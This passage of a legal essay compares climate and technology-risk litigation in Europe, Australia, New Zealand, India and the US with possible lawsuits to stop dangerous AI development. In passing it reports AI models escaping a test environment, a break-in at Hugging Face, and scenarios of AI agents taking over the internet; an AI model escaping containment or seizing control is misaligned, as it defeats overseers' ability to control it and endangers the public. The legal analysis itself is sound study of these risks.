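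The most important step in the case was turning a general duty into a specific target for cutting emissions. Scientists and governments had agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, which meant keeping greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below 450 parts per million. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published a scenario for achieving this in which developed countries would have to cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. Almost every country repeatedly endorsed that range at the annual climate conferences. The Netherlands itself had aimed for 30% until 2011, then adopted a 20% target set at European level without explaining why 20% was enough. The judges therefore only had to hold the government to 25%, the bottom of a range it had already accepted.

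Nobody has worked out a similar chain for AI. A judge could start from the goal of keeping people in control of AI systems, but no agreed calculation leads from that goal to a limit on how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

The government's last defence was that the order interfered with politics. The Supreme Court accepted that judges may not tell parliament to pass a law with particular contents, but held that they may order the state to achieve a result and let it choose the means, even if most of those means require legislation. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, with some help from the pandemic. Anyone could check this from the emissions statistics, but no comparable statistics show whether a country's AI systems are under control.

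### The German ruling on future freedom

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but left most of the later reductions for the government to specify in 2025. A group of mostly young people, along with some residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the Act in a case usually called *Neubauer*, after one of the complainants. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected one of their two main arguments and accepted the other (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

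The German court rejected one argument, that the state had breached its duty to protect life and health. It agreed that the constitution imposes this duty and that the duty covers climate change, even where the danger comes from private companies. But it gave the legislature a lot of leeway in deciding how to fulfil the duty. The court would have found a breach if Germany's plan had never aimed at climate neutrality or had relied entirely on adapting to a warmer world, but neither was the case.

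The complainants won because the Act threatened their future freedom. Germany can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it is to do its share towards the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, which the Act adopted. The Act would have let Germans emit most of that amount by 2030. The government would then have had to restrict nearly every aspect of their lives, since almost everything people do still causes emissions. The court held that Parliament had to spread this burden more fairly over time, and gave it until the end of 2022 to specify what would happen after 2030. Parliament amended the Act within months.

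An AI case in Germany would need to rely on the state's duty to protect its citizens, the argument that lost in the German climate case. German judges would probably accept any serious legislative plan for AI safety, but having no plan at all would be harder to defend. The argument about freedom, which won the climate case, does not carry over well because there is no fixed quantity of AI development for people to use up. A claim that reckless development now will lead to drastic controls on computers later would rest on a guess about future politics, whereas the carbon budget is largely arithmetic.

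Under *Neubauer*, when the science is uncertain, the legislature must consider even indications of serious or irreversible harm, provided they are reliable enough. That principle would help a claim over extinction risk from AI, since extinction is irreversible. But the court derived it from Article 20a of the German constitution, which protects the natural foundations of life. An AI-designed epidemic might fall under that provision, but a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet probably would not.

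### The older women of Switzerland

In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries, ruled on a complaint against Switzerland by four women and an association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The court found that the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and quality of life (European Court of Human Rights, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*). It held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention (court press release, in Backer (2024), *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (ECHR 087 (2024) 09.04.2024)*).

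The four women lost because they did not qualify as victims. The court set a very high bar for individuals because climate change affects everyone, and anyone might otherwise bring a claim. But it let the association bring the case on its members' behalf. American law is close to the reverse, since a group generally needs a named member who could have sued alone. A European association formed to campaign about AI might therefore get a hearing where an American one would not.

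The court required governments to follow a process but did not set a percentage (Baehr, 2025). National authorities must adopt a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions they will allow on the way. Baehr, a lawyer for the association, reads the judgment as also requiring them to base their rules on a national carbon budget, count the emissions from imported goods, and apply the rules in practice.

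A government could follow an AI version of this process without anyone agreeing on a safe level of capability. It would have to identify the most dangerous developments, publish a plan for dealing with them, set dates and report on progress. That would be a modest result for a plaintiff who believes the danger is a few months away, but a judge could require it much more easily than a halt to development.

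Enforcement is also slow. The court left the choice of measures to Switzerland, under the supervision of a committee of European governments. The committee found the Swiss response insufficient and asked for a further report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. The lone dissenter, Judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority went beyond what the court could legitimately do by interpreting the Convention.

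On the same day, the court rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against their own government and 32 others, because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first and the judges saw no grounds for making the other governments responsible for people outside their territory. Someone in Lisbon could therefore complain that Portugal has failed to protect them from AI, but could not use the Convention against another country where a developer trains its models. The United States is also not a party to the Convention.

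### A trial that never happened in New Zealand

In New Zealand the defendants were private companies, as they are in the American AI suits. Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, sued seven companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, for public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new tort of damaging the climate system. He wanted an injunction ordering them to reduce their emissions.

The Court of Appeal threw out all three claims in 2021. It said that in earlier nuisance cases with many polluters, the polluters were known, limited in number and present in court, and that no judge had ever granted an injunction knowing it would do nothing to reduce the harm. Smith's lawyer disputed this history before the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024). He cited nineteenth-century cases in which judges had restrained one of several polluters of a river, and argued that Smith could stop anyone who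 wronged him without having to stop everyone. The companies answered that they were responsible for at most 0.2% of the world's emissions.

The five judges unanimously restored all three claims, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Smith v Fonterra*. They found only that Smith's case was arguable enough for a trial, not that the companies owed him a duty of care. They also suggested that because Smith wanted an injunction, a discretionary remedy, he might not have to prove causation in the same way as someone seeking damages, according to Bar News' *The emergence of a climate change tort*. That suggestion would help anyone who wants to stop an AI developer before an accident. The negligence claim survived largely because the nuisance claim did, so the ruling is weak evidence that the judges thought the companies owed a duty of care.

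Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* (2026) reports that Parliament barred such claims in August 2026, eight months before Smith's trial was due to begin, so the courts will not decide whether Smith would have won. The Court of Appeal's stricter reasoning would weaken an AI claim less than a climate claim, because frontier developers are known and limited in number, and a plaintiff could bring most of the American ones before a single judge.

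### Australia's "core policy" exclusion

Australian judges have twice refused to recognise a duty of care over climate change, although neither case reached the country's top court. In the first, eight teenagers sued the environment minister, who was deciding whether to let a coal mine expand. A trial judge held in 2021 that she owed Australian children a duty to take reasonable care not to injure them. The Full Federal Court, which hears appeals, unanimously reversed that ruling in *Minister for the Environment v Sharma* (2022).

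The three appeal judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice James Allsop thought the duty would require judges to assess high-level government policy, which he considered courts unsuited to do. The other judges relied on the weak connection between the minister and the children, and on the unlimited number of people who might later sue. Their reasons could also protect a company, and they resemble the American worry about "indeterminate" liability. The teenagers did not appeal to the High Court.

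Many countries whose law descends from England's have some version of the policy exclusion. A public body generally owes ordinary care when it carries out a decision, but not when it makes a basic choice about social or economic priorities. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this distinction in *Nelson v. Marchi* (2021), where a woman injured her leg crossing a snowbank that city workers had left along the pavement when they cleared parking spaces. The court held that the city could be liable because the way the workers cleared the spaces was not core policy. To identify core policy, Canadian judges consider how senior the decision-maker was, how much deliberation went into the decision, whether it involved dividing up a budget, and whether it depended on value judgments.

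Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, two community leaders from the low-lying islands of the Torres Strait, brought the second Australian case. According to EDO, an Australian environmental law centre, they argued that the government had to take reasonable steps to protect all Torres Strait Islanders in light of the best available science. They lost in July 2025, although Justice Michael Wigney found that climate change was ravaging the islands and called it "an existential threat to the whole of humanity". He also thought the government had paid hardly any attention to the science when it set its earlier targets.

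Wigney held that setting a national emissions target is core policy, so negligence law does not apply to it. His reasoning was similar to that in *Sharma*, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Pabai decision*. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court of Australia's decision Pabai v Commonwealth* reports that he also found that Australian common law does not protect the enjoyment of custom, tradition and beliefs, so the islanders could not recover for the loss of their way of life.

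*Pabai* shows that good evidence of danger may not be enough to win an AI case, because a judge can believe that a threat to humanity exists and that the government has handled it badly, and still find no duty. The islanders have appealed, arguing that Wigney was wrong to treat the targets as core policy, according to AAP's *Appeal puts climate duty of care back in the spotlight*. Their law firm, Phi Finney McDonald, announced a hearing for 28 to 31 July 2026. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

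The exclusion would probably defeat a negligence claim that a government should license frontier models, because creating a licensing system is as basic a policy choice as setting an emissions target. It would be less likely to protect a government laboratory that tested a dangerous model and carelessly let it escape. It does not protect private developers. OpenAI made a business decision when it resumed its tests in July, even though that decision affected the public.

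### Shell's duty without a number

Dutch courts have gone further than any others in applying a climate duty to a company. In 2021 a trial court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie had sued under the Dutch Civil Code's unwritten standard of care. This is an ordinary rule of tort law, but the judges used human rights and international climate agreements to decide what it required.

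In November 2024 an appeal court in The Hague cancelled the order against Shell but upheld the company's duty of care. The court treated protection from dangerous climate change as a fundamental right, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Case analysis Shell ruling*. Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) notes that Shell's responsibility did not depend on what governments or competitors did. The judges also rejected the idea that a company need only obey existing regulations, because European lawmakers had not meant those rules to be exhaustive.

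Milieudefensie had trouble justifying the 45% cut it sought from Shell. Shell already planned to cut the emissions from its own operations by enough, so there was no threatened breach to prevent. Most of the emissions came from its customers, and the court found no scientific consensus on how quickly an oil and gas company should reduce those. The 45% figure was a global average, and the right figure for one company could be quite different. For example, if Shell sold more gas to a customer who would otherwise burn coal, its own total would rise while the world's fell.

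The judges also doubted that an order would work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which another trader would then sell instead. Milieudefensie argued that an order would at least send a signal to other companies, but the court found this too speculative, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. The firm adds that a later claimant could still win by showing that there is sufficient consensus on a specific target and that enforcing it would be effective.

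The dispute is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, where the two sides argued on 22 May 2026, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). In August, Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) reported that the court's independent legal advisers should deliver their opinion by the end of 2026 and that a ruling should follow in the first half of 2027. The judges can decide only whether the appeal court applied the law properly, so they are more likely to send the case back than to set a reduction percentage themselves.

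Milieudefensie started a second case in April 2026 without waiting for the first to finish. Among other things, it demands that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas. A judge does not have to calculate the right level of emissions for an entire business to bar a company from opening a new field.

The nonprofits in San Francisco could similarly seek a ban on unsafe testing instead of a limit on capability. The argument that someone else will supply the product is also weaker for AI, because very few companies can train a frontier model, whereas almost any fuel trader could replace Shell's resale business.

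### German claims against companies

A case against RWE, a German power company, produced the clearest ruling on how likely a harm must be for a claim to succeed. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that is swelling as a glacier melts. In 2015 he asked RWE to pay about €17,000 towards flood protection, or 0.47% of the cost, to match the company's estimated share of the world's historical industrial emissions. He relied on a section of the German Civil Code that lets owners act against threatened interference with their property.

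In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, an appeal court, accepted that a large emitter could be liable under this section for damage on the other side of the world, and that RWE's small share of emissions did not rule out liability. But the court's experts put the chance of a flood from the lake reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at about 1%. Any water that did reach it would be shallow and unlikely to damage the building. The court found this too small a threat and dismissed the claim without allowing a further appeal.

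One per cent over 30 years is roughly one chance in 3,000 each year. If a German court accepted that AI carried a 10% risk of killing a homeowner, the claim would easily pass that threshold, and the harm would be far worse than minor flooding. But the court might never accept the 10% figure, because an expert on AI extinction has nothing comparable to the lake, slopes and record of past floods that the experts in Hamm could study.

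Germany's top civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was less receptive in March 2026. Its ruling was the first final judgment by a European country's highest civil court on whether private law obliges companies to cut emissions, according to Verfassungsblog. Three directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, had asked the court to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030. The directors tried to extend *Neubauer* to companies. They argued that every car BMW sold used up some of the carbon budget, so the government would have to restrict their freedom sooner.

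The court rejected this for several reasons. The world and Germany as a whole have carbon budgets, but no one has assigned shares to companies or even to transport, as Clean Energy Wire's *Court rejects additional climate responsibilities* reports. Parliament, not the carmakers, would be responsible for any future restrictions. Both companies were complying with European rules that permitted new combustion-engine cars beyond 2030. The judges also thought a lawsuit between two parties was a poor way to balance everyone's interests in the climate.

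A Verfassungsblog post argues that the last point is too cautious, because civil courts exist to decide the parties' rights and duties, even when the consequences are political. A Swiss cantonal court took that view when residents of an Indonesian island sued Holcim, a cement company. Holcim argued that their demands belonged in politics, but the court said it was only applying private law to one company, not setting climate policy. The ruling was preliminary and let the case continue, so it does not show that the islanders will win.

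The German judgments may not affect many other cases. The directors brought an unusual claim and did not allege that the companies' emissions directly harmed their health or property. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, says in *Q&A zur Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum vorzeitigen „Verbrenner-Aus“* that pending climate suits are unaffected. An American AI developer would also find it hard to match the carmakers' compliance with detailed regulations, because no federal agency has set comparable rules for training models.

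### India's Supreme Court on AI

India's Supreme Court has received petitions about AI itself and referred them to the government without ruling on their merits. Anyone can petition the court directly over a violation of fundamental rights, and its judges are known for ambitious orders. It closed one petition about the misuse of AI because the government had already published draft rules, according to LiveLaw's *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content*.

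In August 2026 a lawyer, Narendra Kumar Goswami, asked India's Supreme Court for binding safeguards on the government's use of high-risk AI in welfare, policing and surveillance. The judges said they were not the experts and asked the government to consider his suggestions, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court asks Centre to consider plea flagging high-risk AI*. The risk was that a faulty system might deny people food or pensions, a more familiar kind of injury than human extinction.

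The closest thing to a claim that a state must protect its people from AI came on 30 November. Puneet Bhasin, another lawyer, argued that the constitutional right to life and liberty includes protection from hidden manipulation by social media and AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Refuses To Entertain Plea Against Algorithmic Manipulation* (2026). Hindustan Times' *SC rejects PIL seeking recognition of mental sovereignty as fundamental right* (2026) reports that the two judges called the issue important but said it needed legislation, and told the authorities to examine a submission Bhasin had sent them in October. Justice Joymalya Bagchi remarked that books also influence how their readers think. No one appears to have asked a court anywhere to make a state protect people from an AI catastrophe.

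The same court has been bolder on other subjects. In *M.K. Ranjitsinh v. Union of India* (2024), it recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), it wrote binding rules on sexual harassment at work, which applied until Parliament passed a law 16 years later. The judges took much of their standard from a United Nations treaty on discrimination against women that India had ratified, but Goswami and Bhasin had no equivalent treaty on AI.

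### What could supply a standard for AI?

Judges have been most willing to act when they could take the standard from a constitution, a treaty or a political commitment.

| Case | Where the duty came from | Where a measurable standard came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Human rights treaty | Range endorsed at climate conferences | 25% cut ordered |
| *Neubauer* | Constitution | Paris goal, written into German law | New legislation required |
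| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Human rights treaty | None set; governments must quantify their own path | Violation found |
| *Sharma* and *Pabai* | None found | Not needed, as there was no duty | Claims failed |
| *Shell* (2024) | Civil Code, read with human rights | None for a single company | Duty but no order |
| *Lliuya* | Property law | Experts' estimate of the flood risk | Claim failed |
| BMW and Mercedes | None found | No carbon budget for companies | Claims failed |

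These cases are few, and other explanations are possible. All three successful claims were against European states, so the type of defendant may matter as much as the standard. Australia also shows that a political commitment is not enough, since it had joined the Paris Agreement and set national targets but has no national bill of rights that would have let judges enforce them. In Milieudefensie, by contrast, the court recognised a duty but could not determine the size of the emissions cut it required.

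Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights may already give Europeans a basis for duty-of-care claims over AI. It requires governments to protect people from dangerous industrial activities, including those that private companies run. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. A claimant could argue that the people who build AI have given governments similar warnings. A government could answer that methane explosions were a well-understood danger, while the worst AI scenarios have never happened.

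AI lacks a comparable measurable standard. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a partial counterpart to the IPCC's reports, but it summarises evidence and does not recommend limits. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to manage risks to human rights and to consider banning certain uses of AI. It mostly excludes research on unreleased systems, with an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face might fall within that exception, although the treaty does not specify what makes a test safe.

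The developers' own promises are more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A judge could hold a company to its own threshold, much as the Dutch judges held the government to a range it had endorsed. But each company writes its own threshold and can revise it, and many are descriptions, not numbers. If governments adopted a common threshold, a court would have something closer to the 25% in *Urgenda*.

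Until then, a European claim would have its best chance by following the Swiss case. An association could ask a court to find that its government has no adequate plan for losing control of AI, and the court could require a plan without deciding how capable models may become. The government could comply by publishing deadlines and safety requirements for systems used in its territory, without stopping developers in the United States from training new ones.

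## How have courts handled suits to stop other feared technologies?

People who fear a new technology usually have to sue before anything has gone wrong, which makes their cases harder to prove than those over climate change, which was already doing damage when judges first ruled on it. Plaintiffs have asked courts to stop a particle collider, a field test of engineered bacteria, a nuclear reactor and the nuclear arms race. Only the bacteria plaintiffs won, and the judges in their case did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous.

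### The Hawaii suit against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal trial court in Hawaii, which later dismissed Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI, to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had built the machine in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva to smash subatomic particles together. The plaintiffs feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth by producing a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, a "strangelet" that turned all other matter into its own kind, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole) that set off a runaway reaction.

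It was hard to sue CERN in Hawaii, so the plaintiffs also sued the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that the American role was too small to make the collider such an action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more people than the physicists, but thought it belonged in the political process.

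In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeal judges relied on standing instead. They held that Wagner needed a "credible threat of harm" and had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He would have lost even with a credible threat, because the American government did not control CERN and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The judges marked their decision as non-precedential, so it does not bind courts hearing AI cases.

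The point about control hardly matters for AI, since the plaintiffs in the main suits are suing the companies that build the models. Credibility matters more, and the collider plaintiffs had very little support from physicists. Two Nobel laureates, Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, filed a brief in the trial court. When the plaintiffs implied on appeal that the brief supported them, the physicists objected, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their reply.

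### What the German court required

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, instead wanted Germany, as a CERN member, to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached. She feared that the Earth might otherwise have less than five years left. She relied on the state's constitutional duty to protect life, the same duty that the climate complainants invoked without success in *Neubauer*.

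Three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take her case, but the standard they set favours people who fear a catastrophe. The worse the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Harm on an apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded, judged by the current state of science and technology. If such harm could occur in a comprehensible way that scientists are discussing or cannot completely rule out, the state must take suitable precautions and, if it takes part in the dangerous activity itself, stop doing so.

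The complainant lost because she failed to show that a danger existed. To do so, she had to answer the physicists' counterarguments at a reasonable technical level, without relying on ideas that contradicted the accepted knowledge of the field or on a chain of events that nobody could check independently. She could not just demand that the government disprove her warning. By her own account, some of the ideas she relied on had not been published or worked out. The court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from showing the danger, because otherwise anyone could block any experiment by composing a suitable warning.

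The physicists also had unusually good evidence that their experiment was safe. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without destroying the planet, and some very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could consume them. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because nothing in nature resembles a large group of AI agents working on its own successors.

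Someone bringing an AI case in Germany could meet the court's requirements more easily. Researchers publish detailed work on how people might lose control of AI, and OpenAI has described its own models escaping a test environment. The complainant would still have to explain, step by step, how such an escape could lead to mass deaths. The judges would also give the government the same leeway as in *Neubauer*, and would not settle a scientific dispute that officials have examined responsibly. The government would point to the European Union's AI Act, which already places duties on the developers of the most capable models.

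### Johnson's advice to the judge

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes two other European attempts that failed. CERN's treaty immunity defeated a suit in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights turned down an urgent request in a short email that gave no reasons. Johnson, a law professor, thought a court should decide such a case on the merits, and he named artificially intelligent machines among the dangers that might lead to the next such case.

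American judges rarely forbid conduct just because it is careless, since it may never hurt anyone. Johnson found a useful exception in *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A railway wanted to stop a Kentucky mine from removing the underground coal pillars that supported a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeal judges reversed that ruling, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." AI plaintiffs will want to quote this, but the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, so the main doubt was whether anyone would be in the way. The US Supreme Court has since held, in the Navy sonar case, that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

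A judge might try to decide the case by comparing costs and benefits. Judge Richard Posner made this comparison for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, assuming a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction in each of ten years. Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly different guesses about the value of the research and of a human life.

| | Posner | Johnson |
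|---|---:|---:|
| Value placed on each life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Benefit of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the machine | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

The calculation is of little use to a judge because the result depends so heavily on guesses. Small changes in them turn the collider from a waste of money into a bargain. Both values used for a life are also very low. At $5 million, a more usual figure in 2009, the expected loss would be about $30 billion and the collider would look like a terrible idea.

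Expert witnesses are not much more help, because they all have a stake in the answer. Johnson says they fear for either their livelihoods or their lives. A judge applying *Daubert* would ask whether anyone has tested the plaintiffs' theory, but a test that confirmed it would cause the disaster they are suing to prevent. The judge would also ask whether most scientists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs' complaint is that those scientists have misjudged their own experiment.

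Johnson proposes that the judge examine the scientists instead of the physics. The judge would ask whether the theory behind their assurances is new and still changing, whether they might have miscalculated, whether they work in a group that discourages doubt, and whether they gain if the experiment goes ahead. Lawyers can investigate all of this by demanding documents and questioning witnesses, without mastering the equations.

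CERN's safety assurances about its collider had a poor record. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Within two years, theorists had shown that CERN's collider might. The next assurance was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading expert questioned that in 2004. By 2008 the safety case relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and everyone who wrote the two main papers behind it had ties to CERN. The Long Island collider's record was worse. Its safety reviewers, who included Wilczek, calculated that under one set of assumptions the chance of destroying the Earth was below one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected, they changed the figure to one in 50,000.

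Johnson borrows a formula from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg to show why such errors matter. An expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed.

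Nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the argument were flawed, so the example's figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, and the result depends on it. Finding that a safety paper has biased authors does not make a black hole more likely. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were slim and did not say whether a judge should stop the machine. The collider did no harm and found the Higgs boson in 2012, and AI developers can cite that discovery as an example of what a mistaken injunction would have prevented.

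The formula works differently for AI because the experts' estimates start much higher. If a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and there is an even chance that the reasoning is worthless and the true risk is zero, the combined risk is still 5%. A judge could divide that by another hundred and still have a risk of one in 2,000, higher than any the collider reviewers conceded.

Johnson worried that physicists would play down a danger to protect their careers, whereas AI executives have warned about their own products. Statements against the speaker's own interest are usually more believable, but a sceptical judge might wonder whether these warnings also advertise how powerful the models are, or invite regulations that smaller rivals could not afford. Johnson's questions would do more damage to the developers' reassurances, such as Amodei's claim that the right choices could make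 the risks very small, because the developers have a great deal of money at stake and the technology changes every few months.

### The experiment a court did stop

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, approved a plan by two University of California scientists to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect them from frost. It would have been the first NIH-approved deliberate release of engineered organisms to go ahead. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued, again under NEPA. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the scientists planned to start around 25 May 1984. The judge stopped them a week earlier and also barred NIH from approving any other release.

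In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the ban on the one experiment until NIH had assessed it properly, but lifted the wider ban. The court quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk". NIH had written in the 1970s that ending an experiment would not stop a dangerous organism that was already spreading. The plaintiffs only had to show that NIH had probably skipped a step the statute required, not that such a spread was likely.

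Geneticists had helped create the rules behind the case. In 1974 they called for a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines that banned deliberate releases. NIH later gave its director power to make exceptions, and the frost experiment was one. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have also warned about their own field's work, but no federal agency has turned their warning into rules that a judge could enforce.

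The victory in *Heckler* did not last. Another court upheld a federal permit to test altered bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), and in April 1987 scientists sprayed the bacteria on potatoes in northern California without any known harm. A judge cannot use NEPA to forbid a project once the agency has done the required study. The Ninth Circuit allowed a government laboratory for dangerous germs to go ahead because officials had considered the risk that terrorists would attack it or steal a pathogen, according to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). *Heckler* would also be harder to win today because the US Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer heavily to agencies' environmental reviews.

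A plaintiff suing to stop AI development has a more basic problem, because NEPA covers federal agencies' actions and a company doesn't need federal approval to train a model. NEPA might apply to a data centre on federal land, but the review would mostly cover matters such as electricity and water.

### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must bear

The German collider ruling drew on an older case about nuclear power. In 1972 officials granted the first permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The regional court thought that parliament should have set more specific rules for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the constitutional court.

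In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the country's Atomic Energy Act. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, which the court read to mean that the worse a possible accident would be, the less likely it had to be. The court held that the law did not have to guarantee that no accident would ever happen, because some risk remains after every precaution and citizens have to accept it as part of living in a technological society. The judges added that they had no legal standard for replacing the politicians' assessment of the technology with their own, but that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new dangers appeared.

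AI developers are more likely to cite the part about risks that citizens must bear than the conditions attached to it. Rybski explains in a chapter on the doctrine that people must accept the remaining risk only as long as the law on nuclear power meets the court's requirements. American AI developers work under no comparable licensing law, and a one-in-four chance of things going very badly is not what people would ordinarily call a remaining risk.

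Kalkar also differs from the collider case because everyone agreed that plutonium could kill people, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. CERN's critics could not show that the collider would create anything dangerous. Among claims about AI, one about agents breaking into computers resembles Kalkar, while one about human extinction can look more like the collider case.

The Kalkar reactor never ran. The state government withheld the final permit, and the project ended in 1991. Politicians also decided to give up nuclear power altogether. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government restarted a phase-out it had put off only months before, according to Kersten (2012). The last reactors closed in 2023.

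### The Marshall Islands and nuclear disarmament

The Marshall Islands had direct evidence of the danger of nuclear weapons, because the United States tested 67 of them there between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the country filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. It argued that they were breaching a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which appears in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six claims did not proceed.

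In October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three without considering disarmament. They held that there had been no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because it had not made its complaint clear enough for the other states to know it opposed them. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the court's president broke the tie. The Marshall Islands could have avoided this by sending a formal complaint first. But in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude most claims about nuclear disarmament.

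The Marshall Islands had also sued the United States in a federal court in California. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017). The judges held that private parties and foreign states cannot enforce Article VI in American courts. They also thought that ordering the president to negotiate would intrude on foreign policy and might achieve nothing, since other countries could refuse to take part.

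A suit asking an American judge to make the president negotiate an AI treaty with China would lose for the same reasons, but a suit to make OpenAI seal its test environments properly would not require such negotiations.

### Which differences would matter for AI?

| | Who gave the warning | Earlier incidents | Review a court could enforce | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider cases | Mostly outsiders | None | None that applied | Governments and CERN |
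| *Heckler* | Campaigners, and earlier the geneticists themselves | None known | NEPA | A federal agency and a state university |
| *Kalkar* | A neighbour and a lower court | Accidents at other reactors | Nuclear licensing law | Licensing officials |
| Marshall Islands cases | A country that had suffered nuclear tests | Nuclear attacks and tests | None | States |
| AI suits of 2026 | Developers and outsiders | Break-ins with limited damage | No federal licence or review | Mostly private companies |

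Suing a private company will probably help AI plaintiffs most at the start of a case, because a company has no treaty immunity and no foreign policy of its own. The collider plaintiffs, by contrast, never got the machine's operator into court. But constitutional duties and NEPA bind governments, so a plaintiff who sues a company has to find a claim in tort or consumer law.

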